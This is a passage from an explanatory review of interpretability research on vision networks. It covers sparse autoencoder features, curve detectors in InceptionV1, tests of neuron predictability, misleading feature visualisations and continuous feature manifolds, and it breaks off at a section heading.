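There may also be no single correct set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose made this point in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Bricken and colleagues' figures are consistent with it, since half of their features had no match above 0.72 in the second transformer. They suggested that some mismatches could be different ways of splitting the same features, and that there may be no definite number of features.

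Gorton's paper doesn't settle this for curves, because it doesn't compare runs that differ only in their random starting weights.

The last doubt is whether SAE features are useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect properties of a text from a model's activations. Probes that used SAE features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. This is a demanding test for a method meant to reveal what a network represents, because an ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations that helps it detect the property.

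Templeton and colleagues had earlier reported a comparison more favourable to SAEs. They made directions from the same few examples they had used to find certain features. They couldn't interpret these directions, and in most cases the directions failed to change Claude's behaviour as intended, even where the SAE features had succeeded. They limited this conclusion to cases with very few examples. They also argued that an autoencoder can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because someone has to choose its target in advance.

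The nearest practical test for convolutional networks used neurons rather than SAE features. Cammarata and colleagues traced outlines in photographs with the original curve neurons, but they didn't compare the results in detail with established methods, and they expected a well-tuned classical algorithm to do better. Researchers could add Gorton's detectors to the same procedure. If the detectors carry information that the ten neurons lack, the tracing should improve most at the orientations where the neurons left gaps.

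## Sparse autoencoders on other vision models, and tests of interpretability

Cammarata and Gorton chose the units they described and mostly judged for themselves what those units meant. Other researchers have tried stricter tests, such as asking people outside the project to predict how a unit will respond or changing a feature and checking what happens. Most of these tests used networks other than InceptionV1.

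### Asking people to predict a neuron's response

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested randomly chosen units from nine image classifiers, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced very low activations. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activated the unit. The example images were photographs in one version of the task and feature visualisations in the other.

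Online workers gave more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if people guessed only when they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials.

The researchers thought larger networks might be easier to interpret, since a network with more neurons could store fewer features in each one. But none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the two most recent, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored lower. Most of the differences were small. People could predict neurons' responses in the other eight networks almost as well, which partly answers the worry that InceptionV1 is unusually easy to interpret.

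For two versions of the ResNet-50 network, the researchers made these easy trials harder by taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range. Accuracy fell sharply when the new photographs came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and people shown feature visualisations did little better than guessing. For people shown photographs as explanations, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People had evidently learned what a neuron's most extreme images looked like but could not predict much of its ordinary behaviour.

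The curve neuron 3b:379 would probably also be harder to predict in the middle of its range, where Cammarata's sample contained flat, tilted and broken curves. This drop in predictability would reflect the neuron's tuning, not a second meaning.

The task is also poorly suited to curve detectors because it ranks images by a neuron's average activation over all positions. Suppose a photograph with one clear curve activates a curve detector at 100 in five of 784 positions, while a photograph of fish scales activates it at 10 in 200 positions. The averages are 0.6 and 2.6, so the photograph of scales would rank higher, and participants might conclude that the neuron detects scales.

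A high score doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning, either. The examples for 4e:55 would probably include both cats and cars, and someone shown a new photograph of a cat could match it to the cats and answer correctly. The test measures how predictable a neuron is, and a polysemantic neuron can be predictable.

### When feature visualisations mislead

Photographs helped participants more than feature visualisations did in every model where Zimmermann and colleagues tried both. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a visualisation can also be completely wrong. They added a "fooling circuit" to the last layer of InceptionV1. Suppose one unit, F, responds to feathers and another, D, to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that appears during feature visualisation. Three new units then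 compute

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large constant. For photographs, B is zero and A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, C is zero and the optimisation produces a doughnut. The researchers did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

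Nobody had tampered with the network that Cammarata studied. But the circuit works by sending optimised images along a different path from photographs, and something similar could happen in an ordinary network. To check, Geirhos and colleagues visualised the class units in the last layer of an unmodified InceptionV1 and compared the activations these pictures caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. Their measure amounts to

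(s_vis − s_other) / (s_same − s_other)

where s_vis is the correlation between a photograph of a class and that class's visualisation, s_same is the correlation between two photographs of the class, and s_other is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes the picture of a cat much as it processes another photograph of a cat. At 0, the picture is no closer to a cat photograph than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

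The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

This is less worrying for curve detectors than for units that detect whole objects. A picture can have quite different edges and colours from a photograph and still represent a cat well, so some of the mismatch in early layers is harmless. A curve detector also has only a few layers below it, and plain drawings of the curve in its visualisation activate it strongly. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on curve neurons, though it would only require comparing the mixed3a activations for a visualised curve with those for photographed curves.

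Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can infer very little about a unit's other responses from the images that activate it most and least. For any such unit, another possible unit has the same two extremes but responds so differently to other images that no rule based on the extremes can predict both. For example, two units could respond most strongly to the same image of a curve, while one ignores fur and the other responds to it almost as strongly. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about the unit. Cammarata and colleagues had several other kinds of evidence, so the theorem doesn't undermine their case as a whole.

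### Comparing neurons with other directions

Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, asked whether other directions in activation space are easier to interpret. They replaced the human judges with an interpretability index, which is the average similarity between the five images that activate a direction most strongly:

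index(u) = average of sim(x_j, x_k) over the top five images for direction u

Their main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images cause in a separate, already trained network. They checked it on the test that Zimmermann's participants had taken. In the early layers of ResNet-50, it predicted people's choices moderately well (0.71 at best, where guessing scores 0.5). It did worse in later layers, so they concentrated on an early layer, with 256 neurons, of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

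The directions came from several methods, including k-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as a direction. Directions from k-means and from a sparse autoencoder both scored higher than neurons, but the sparse autoencoder's best score (−0.0188, in arbitrary units) was lower than that of k-means (−0.0159).

The experiment by Klindt and colleagues was a weak test of sparse autoencoders. They averaged each image's activations over all positions and trained on the resulting 50,000 vectors, whereas Gorton used 12 million vectors from individual positions. Averaging combines activations from the whole image, so a curve in one corner would barely affect the result.

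K-means also has a built-in advantage because it groups images with similar activation vectors, and such images are likely to look alike whether or not the network uses the centre of the cluster. Klindt and colleagues found the same gap between neurons and clusters in an untrained network, so the gap can't be evidence that training put features into superposition. Training did change what the directions represented. Colour predicted the responses best before training, and object category became a much better predictor afterwards.

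A simpler experiment added neurons together in pairs. The researchers defined a pair's synergy as

index(a + b) − max(index(a), index(b))

Most pairs were harder to interpret than the more interpretable of their two neurons, but a good fraction were easier. Neurons that were already easy to interpret gained least from being paired. If this holds for InceptionV1, combining a clean curve neuron with others would do little to improve its interpretability, and most of the benefit would come from combining ambiguous neurons.

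The researchers repeated the clustering on recordings from 449 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The clusters again beat single sites, but k-means has the same built-in advantage on these recordings.

### Scores based on similar images

The five top images say nothing about weaker responses. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, deal with this by using a large set of images and giving more weight to those that activate the unit strongly. In outline, the monosemanticity score of a unit is

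MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

where a_n is the unit's activation on image n, s_nm is the similarity of images n and m, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Pach and colleagues apply it to vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, and conclude that sparse autoencoders learn monosemantic features in them.

The score would probably be too low for a curve detector, because clocks, bowls and wheels may all contain the same arc but are not similar images. Suppose two images of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.8 and two images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. A unit that responds equally to cats and cars would score about 0.45, because half of its image pairs show the same kind of object. A curve detector that responds equally to ten kinds would score about 0.17, because only a tenth of its pairs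 do. The polysemantic cat-and-car unit would therefore appear more monosemantic than the curve detector.

This score can also favour SAE features over neurons because the features are sparser. A neuron that is at least slightly active on every image gives weight to many unrelated pairs of images, which pulls its score towards the average similarity of the dataset. An SAE feature avoids this because it is zero on most images. Raising each neuron's threshold until it fires as rarely as the features it is compared with could separate the effect of sparsity from that of finding better directions.

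The score also can't detect missed cases, since images on which a unit is silent have no weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, use a standard measure that does count them:

F1 = 2ps / (p + s)

Here p is the unit's specificity and s is its sensitivity. A boundary detector that fires only on boundaries but misses half of them would have p = 1 and s = 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Zhang and colleagues tried this on features from DINOv3, a vision transformer, using ten ImageNet classes as concepts. Somebody has to supply the concept, so a unit that responds consistently to something without a name will score badly. This is why they treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary.

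### Changing features in vision transformers

The closest parallel to Gorton's curve result is the family of curve features, mentioned earlier, from the second layer of a vision transformer. Most other work on transformers has studied later layers and more recognisable content, and has gone further than the work on InceptionV1 in testing what features do. All the results in this part come from transformers, so they can't show that curve features in a convolutional network have similar effects.

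Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, studied CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They trained autoencoders on the activation vectors of image patches, with 24,576 features for CLIP. To test a feature, they encode a vector, change that feature's activation, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. This is equivalent to

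x' = x + (f'_i − f_i) d_i

where f_i and f'_i are the old and new activations of feature i and d_i is its direction. Adding back the error matters because otherwise a change in the output could come from bad reconstruction.

In one example, a classifier using CLIP's activations labeled a photograph as a blue jay. When the researchers reduced a feature for blue feathers, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another, they suppressed a sand feature in DINOv2 throughout an image. A patch-level classifier then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the rest of the image stayed almost the same.

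These changes are specific enough to suggest that the features affect the output in roughly the way their descriptions imply. But the researchers found the features by hand and mainly present selected examples, so it isn't clear how often such an intervention works. The examples also don't show that an SAE feature is better for this than other directions. For example, subtracting a direction fitted to labelled photographs of blue birds might also produce the nutcracker.

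*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) measured more systematically how far CLIP's features can steer its output. It also used the features to defend against typographic attacks, in which a word such as "tiger" written on a photograph makes CLIP classify the photograph as a tiger. The method matched or beat the best existing defences. This result is more practical than any yet reported for curve features.

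Even when altering a feature changes the predicted label, there is still some doubt about what the feature represents. Blue feathers and a particular wing pattern may occur in the same patches, and removing either could change the predicted species. To make the change visible, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, alter a feature in one of two transformers, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, then use a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. Increasing one feature made a bird's tail feathers whiter, although the feature's top examples could also have suggested that it represented the tail's pose or birds in flight.

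They used a version of Zimmermann's task to test whether such pictures help, with the language model GPT-5.6-Terra as the judge. For each of 1,000 features, the judge had to pick which of two new photographs activated the feature more. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for DINOv3 on a dataset of North American birds and on ImageNet.

| Evidence given to the judge | Birds | ImageNet |
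|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus altered images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Images with low activation helped more than the altered ones. The altered images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, usually by one or two percentage points, but slightly reduced it for DINOv3 on ImageNet. Written descriptions did worst, even though the same model had generated them. This is a reason to be cautious about the automated explanations common in language-model research.

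These figures are not comparable with the 80% for neurons in Zimmermann's study. Gu and colleagues paired photographs that the network represented as similar overall, which makes the task harder. They also excluded features that fired on more than 0.1% of images, which would remove any ordinary curve detector.

The interventions were unreliable. When the researchers turned a patch feature up or down, its measured activation moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time. The rate was 87.0% for features of the token that summarises the whole image, which they changed by adjusting many patch features together. Some of the failures may come from the autoencoder and some from the decoder. The decoder has learned what images look like, so it raises the same problem as feature visualisation that uses a second model.

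### Different features from each run

Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Copacabana's patterned pavement but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The nearest candidate in DINOv2's dictionary responded to lamps. They concluded that learning from captions gives CLIP cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it, because another training run of the autoencoder might have found it.

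*Archetypal SAE* (Fel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dictionaries differ between runs. The researchers trained autoencoders on the same data four times, changing only the random seed. A measure of this kind pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and averages the cosine similarity of their directions:

stability = (1/m) Σ d_i · d'_π(i)

where m is the number of features and π is the pairing that gives the highest total. TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2 scored about 0.5. This is well above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 10,000 others in a 768-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. But the average doesn't reveal whether half the features recurred exactly or all of them recurred roughly.

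The researchers proposed constraining the directions, which made the dictionaries much more similar without worsening reconstruction. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces this improvement to the starting directions, which k-means chose and every run shared, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When the runs started from different directions, the constraint gave no advantage. A high stability score therefore means little unless training brings the dictionaries closer together than they were at the start.

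These experiments concern DINOv2. A stability score for Gorton's curve features would have to account for orientation. Otherwise, a detector at 20 degrees in one run and its counterpart at 30 degrees in another would count as an imperfect match, even if both dictionaries covered the full range of curves.

### Other convolutional networks

Researchers have trained fewer sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks than on transformers. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design, to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. Sharma then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's final 7 by 7 grid of activation vectors.

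Several features responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as cockpits, landing gear, the windows of business jets and the struts between a biplane's wings. But many did not correspond neatly to one part. One feature responded mostly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and only on the Boeing 737. It might be polysemantic, or represent something about the 737 that appears near both parts. Patches this late in the network take in so much of the image that it is hard to tell which part caused the response.

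The autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, but this doesn't show that it separated them well. Each vector has 768 values, so 1,536 features could copy every vector exactly, with one feature for the positive side of each axis and one for the negative. Good reconstruction is informative only if few features are active at once. The dataset is also small, with 8,000 training images that supply about 392,000 vectors, or 48 for each feature.

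Sharma's tests include controls that Gorton's and Bozoukov's papers lack. One test blurs the part of the image where a feature is active and compares the result with blurring a random part. Another sets the feature to zero inside the network and compares the result with removing a random feature and with reconstruction alone. Sharma concludes that the features are relevant to the classifier's decisions but that the evidence for a class is often spread over several features and places. Sharma tested eight features chosen for being easy to interpret, so the results can't establish how typical these findings are.

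Bereska and colleagues used autoencoders to study how superposition in convolutional networks relates to adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but can make a classifier mislabel it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes these attacks easier, because overlapping features interfere with one another and an attacker could exploit the interference. If so, adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify the altered images correctly, should reduce superposition.

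To test this, Bereska and colleagues tracked the effective number of features, the entropy-based count described earlier, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The count rose to as much as twice its original value when there were two classes to distinguish, and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In the residual network at full width, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

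This is good evidence against the simple prediction, at least in small networks, but the count depends on the autoencoder. The researchers used the same λ throughout, so if adversarial training changes the scale of the activations, it could change the count even when the network represents the same features.

Adversarially trained networks often seem easier to interpret. In Zimmermann's study, feature visualisations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary version. Less superposition would be a natural explanation, but Bereska and colleagues show that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. Their experiments don't show whether that number rose or fell in the ResNet-50, which is a much larger network trained on a much harder task. They also don't show which features disappeared from the early layers of their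 smaller residual network, where one would expect to find curve detectors.

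## Curve orientation: separate features or one continuous variable

A curve can face any direction, but both the neurons and the sparse autoencoder features divide orientation among a set of separate detectors. The number of detectors differs between the two, and a larger autoencoder might produce even more. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that InceptionV1 represents orientation as one continuous variable, and that the division into separate detectors reflects how people interpret the network.

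### A loop in activation space

As a curve in an image rotates through a full turn, the activation vector at its centre changes gradually and ends where it began, so it traces a closed loop in mixed3b's 480-dimensional space. Researchers call a loop like this a feature manifold.

The simplest loop is a circle in a plane. The vector (cos θ, sin θ) gives the curve's orientation θ, and its length can be scaled to show how strong the curve is.

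Finding a loop is weak evidence for a continuous variable, because the network's activations change continuously with the input pixels. Rotating any drawing therefore produces a loop, even in a layer that contains only separate detectors. The shape of the loop could be more informative. Suppose the detectors are evenly spaced and have the same Gaussian tuning as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 18 degrees. With ten detectors, the activation vector is about 16% shorter for a curve halfway between two detectors than for a curve at one detector's peak, so the loop has ten shallow dents. With 20 detectors, the dents almost disappear, and the activations can no longer show whether the layer has separate detectors or a continuous variable. The remaining questions are whether later layers treat some orientations differently and which description is easier to work with.

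### Tiling the loop

Features tile a manifold when each one covers a small stretch of it. Take a circle of radius one and n evenly spaced directions, and rebuild each point using only the nearest direction. The worst points are halfway between two directions, at an angle of 180°/n to both, and the reconstruction misses them by

worst residual = sin(180°/n)

| Directions | Worst residual | Average squared error |
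|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Each doubling of the number of directions roughly halves the worst residual but never brings it to zero. Since adding directions always reduces the error, we can't use reconstruction error to determine a true number of curve detectors. Extra features also help an autoencoder that combines neighbouring directions, because they lower the L1 penalty, as calculated earlier.

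If curve orientation is continuous, the detectors Gorton found to fill the gaps were missing only from the list of neurons. A dictionary with 20 evenly spaced curve features would likewise be "missing" 20 detectors halfway between them, and a dictionary with 40 would include those.

By contrast, the number of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 and the gaps between their preferred orientations don't depend on how someone studies the layer.

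### Learning the rotated copies together

Gorton's group crosscoder, which recovered the families of early features, uses rotated and reflected copies of each image during training. It receives the activation vector for one image and has to predict the vectors for 32 versions of that image (16 rotations and their mirror images), each at the matching position:

f = ReLU(W_e x_0 + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

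Here x_0 contains the 480 activations for the original image, and x̂ contains 32 × 480 = 15,360 predicted activations. Each feature therefore has 32 directions instead of one. For a curve feature, the 16 rotation directions show how the layer responds as the curve turns in steps of 22.5 degrees, giving 16 points along the loop.

To rotate a feature, Gorton moves its directions along by one place. The similarity of features i and j is the best match over all 32 transformations:

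S_ij = max over g of cos(f_i, g·f_j)

The plot based on this measure has a cluster of "divots and corners" whose members range from angular to curved, so sharpness may be another continuous variable.

The method shows that members of a family are alike up to rotation, but it doesn't determine how many members there are. Each feature still fires for particular orientations of the original image, and Gorton chose the 16 steps. The method also can't group features that differ in radius or colour unless someone adds those changes to the set of transformations.

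### How many features a manifold can absorb

If a larger autoencoder keeps adding curve features, it has fewer left for everything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath examined how serious this could become in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat training as a division of N features among the properties in the data, with the aim of minimising

Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

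where p_i is how often property i occurs and L_i is the loss on it when it gets n_i features. A property that is simply present or absent needs one feature. For a manifold, the loss falls gradually, and they model it as n^(−β). They also assume that the property ranked i-th by frequency occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−(1+α)).

The number of properties the autoencoder finds grows in proportion to N when β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many features would find only about five times as many properties.

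A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's features. In one simulation, where the most common property was a manifold and all the others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million properties. A rough calculation gives a similar number. In units of the manifold's frequency, adding a feature to a manifold that already has n features reduces the loss by about β n^(−(1+β)), while adding a feature for the property ranked k reduces it by about k^(−1.5). With β at 0.05 and n near 100 million, the two gains are equal when k is about 3 million.

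Orientation alone shouldn't take up this many features. In the nearest-direction example, the average squared error is roughly π²/(3n²), so β is 2. Michaud and colleagues found that an autoencoder could use dozens of features on a circle before the loss levelled off. The low values of β, around 0.05, came from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. A curve manifold would be closer to this case if it also varied in radius, colour and contrast.

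Their best argument that the problem is not serious is that real features vary in strength. When they trained autoencoders on points whose length ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about 2d features for a manifold in d dimensions, enough for one feature in each direction along each axis. This is probably because a feature needs a threshold to respond to only a small arc of a circle, and no single threshold gives narrow tuning at every strength. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a feature fires within 26 degrees of its direction for points of length 1, within 63 degrees for points of length 2, and never for points of length 0.5.

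The features Gorton found in mixed3b are narrowly tuned, even though curves in photographs vary in strength, so the result for simple shapes doesn't carry over directly. This may be partly because the curve loop isn't flat.

The evidence from real networks is mixed. Michaud and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on all of mixed3b, and a meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Tiling would produce this, but so would duplicate features. An L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates, because two identical features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. In dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2, such close neighbours were rare. In one dictionary that the researchers examined, the nearest neighbours of these features were all dead.

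Nobody knows the real value of α either. In the Gemma dictionaries, firing rates fell with rank at exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which Michaud and colleagues inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so the measured exponents would make α negative, and the problem wouldn't arise. Tiling and feature absorption could also have distorted the firing rates. The researchers leave open whether real autoencoders waste features in this way.

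### Capture, shattering and dilution

An autoencoder can also represent a manifold without tiling it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold and serves as a coordinate system for it. In shattering, separate features cover separate regions and rarely fire together. Dilution is in between, with many overlapping and partly redundant features.

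The first experiment used artificial activations in 128 dimensions, made by adding together points from known shapes such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. TopK autoencoders with 512 features captured these shapes best when about four features were active at a time. Fewer active features broke the shapes into pieces, and many more diluted them. The same method can therefore produce different lists of features from the same manifold, depending on how many features the researcher allows to be active at once.

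Five types of autoencoder were tested on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as temperature, colour and days of the week. Reconstructing each concept's manifold well took far more features than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Many features had tuning curves much like those of curve detectors. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to particular decades and others to years with a particular last digit.

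Dilution makes it hard to recognise which features belong together. Curves are an easy case because every member of the family obviously responds to a curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a harder case, a manifold of words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore". The automatic labels for the 23 SAE features that reconstruct it included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about statistical correlation. It would be hard to guess from reading those labels one at a time that the features had rhyme in common.

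Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup such features automatically. Comparing the features' directions didn't work, since features for different parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. They had more success grouping features by which ones fired together or excluded one another, after adjusting for how often each fired. The test was small, with three features from each of three manifolds. Gorton's crosscoder avoids the same problem by rotating features before comparing them.

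Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds may also explain why autoencoders with different random seeds learn different features. They tested only language models and artificial data, so this explanation is plausible for curves but has not been tested directly.

### Blocks instead of directions

A block-sparse featurizer learns the groups during training. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues divide the code into G blocks of b numbers each and reconstruct an activation vector as

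x̂ = z_1 D_1 + z_2 D_2 + … + z_G D_G

where z_g is the list of numbers in block g and D_g contains that block's b directions. For each input, the main versions keep the k blocks with the largest |z_g| and set the rest to zero. The length of z_g shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the input lies. The numbers can be negative, because a ReLU would confine each block to one corner of its subspace. With b = 1, each block is a single direction, as in a sparse autoencoder.

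A single two-dimensional block can reconstruct the whole circle of curve orientations exactly, with z = (cos θ, sin θ). An ordinary sparse autoencoder would need two active features to represent both coordinates, but it can approximate a point on the circle with one feature whose direction is close to it. When few features can be active at once, this favors tiling the circle with many features, each covering a small range of orientations. Fel and colleagues argue that this is why autoencoders divide InceptionV1's curves among so many detectors.

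They then trained a block-sparse featurizer on InceptionV1, with 16 dimensions per block. One block responded to drawn curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron or SAE feature responded to only a narrow range. To see how the block encoded orientation, they split its output into waves with one, two, three or more peaks per full rotation of the curve. The last row of the table is a separate calculation for evenly spaced detectors with the Gaussian tuning used above.

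| Share of variation | 1 peak | 2 peaks | 3 peaks | 4 peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Separate Gaussian detectors | 39% | 29% | 18% | 9% |

Fel and colleagues checked that the higher waves weren't noise. They kept the one-peaked wave, replaced the rest of the response with random noise of the same size, and passed the result through the same block. Each higher wave then accounted for only about 0.04% of the variation. They connect the two-peaked wave with the echoes in earlier curve neurons.

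The waves are real, but they aren't evidence for a continuous variable over separate detectors. The idealised detectors in the last row give almost the same shares as the network's raw response, because any narrow tuning curve contains higher waves. The waves are largely another way of describing how narrow the petals are in a radial tuning curve.

The loop bends through more than two dimensions, which makes nearby orientations easier to tell apart. Directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71 on a flat circle, but only about 0.27 with the block's mixture of waves. A later neuron can therefore respond to one orientation without responding much to the other.

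Fel, Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE features are an artifact of the method. This is reasonable for the SAE features, whose number depends on the dictionary. It is less convincing for the neurons, because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each one separately and its weights connect particular orientations to one another. Their curve experiment also only shows that one block can hold the whole loop. They didn't change an orientation within the block and check how later layers responded.

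### Other concepts in vision models

Block-sparse featurizers also did well on artificial data, where each of the three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of the known shapes, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, note that the autoencoder could use its best group of directions in this comparison. But they built the data as a sum of manifolds, which is the structure that block-sparse featurizers assume.

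For the vision transformer DINOv3, whose true features are unknown, the methods were compared by how many bits each needs to describe an activation vector. The total includes the bits for specifying which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks can greatly reduce the bits needed to specify what is active. Identifying 20 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, while identifying 60 active directions out of 30,000 takes about 620.

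Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The best block size was two to four dimensions for the version the researchers mainly used. For another version it ranged from one to three, and a one-dimensional block is the same as a single direction. The researchers trust the general trend more than the exact numbers. When they allowed each block 16 dimensions, blocks used about three on average, by a measure that counts the dimensions carrying most of the variation. This result doesn't prove that most visual concepts are continuous, since a block could also hold three ordinary features that often occur together.

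Lighting is a clearer example because a computer can control it exactly. Fel and colleagues rendered 12 three-dimensional models while moving a virtual sun, then searched for blocks that varied with the sun's position. The strength of one block varied with the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another block varied with the amount of shadow. Both blocks responded to all 12 objects, so they probably did not represent any particular shape.

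They also changed activations inside an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Moving through one block produced pretzels with different twists, and moving through other blocks varied hats and cups of coffee. These changes show that positions within a block can affect the output, which the curve experiment could not show. However, the examples were selected, and the axes of the grids had no simple meaning. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) later applied the method to models that control robots, where many separate SAE features tiled a helix.

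### The case for keeping directions

Directions can still be useful for describing a continuous feature. In the July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah separates two claims that researchers had often treated as one: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature produces a longer vector in the same direction. A loop of curve orientations can meet both requirements.

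Olah considers linearity the much more important claim. If it is false, researchers will have to rethink basic questions, such as what a weight between two layers means. Most existing methods need little change if features are linear but have several dimensions. For curves, researchers could still multiply the direction for a 20-degree curve by the weights to mixed4a. Repeating this for every angle would give a smooth graph of the curve's effect instead of a list of separate connections.

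The second condition is also relevant to tiling. If stronger curves produce longer vectors, the activations vary in length, and Michaud and colleagues found that extra features soon stopped helping in that case. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* argues for looking at manifolds but recommends that researchers keep using directions as long as they remember what each one leaves out.

The two descriptions fit together best in a study of a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and compared them to curve detectors.

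The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. At most counts, two of the ten features are active, and the ten reconstruct the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near each feature's direction. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's count with another inside the six-dimensional space, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

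The continuous description also made one step of the calculation easier to understand. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is near. Described with separate features, the same step involves many interactions between pairs of them. But the researchers needed the features to discover the curve, and they could study the curve directly only because they knew how to count characters.

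They also found the character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split by line width. On a perfect circle, a larger dictionary could always improve by adding directions, so this stability suggests that training in practice produces a fairly consistent set of features, each covering part of the curve. These features would then be convenient reference points along the curve, even if the model represents every count in between.

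## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons needed splitting

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for this mixing. Cammarata had worked on both *Curve Detectors* and *Zoom In*, and in the essay withdrew some of those earlier conclusions. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable as they are, without a second network to split them up.

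### The cat-and-car neuron again

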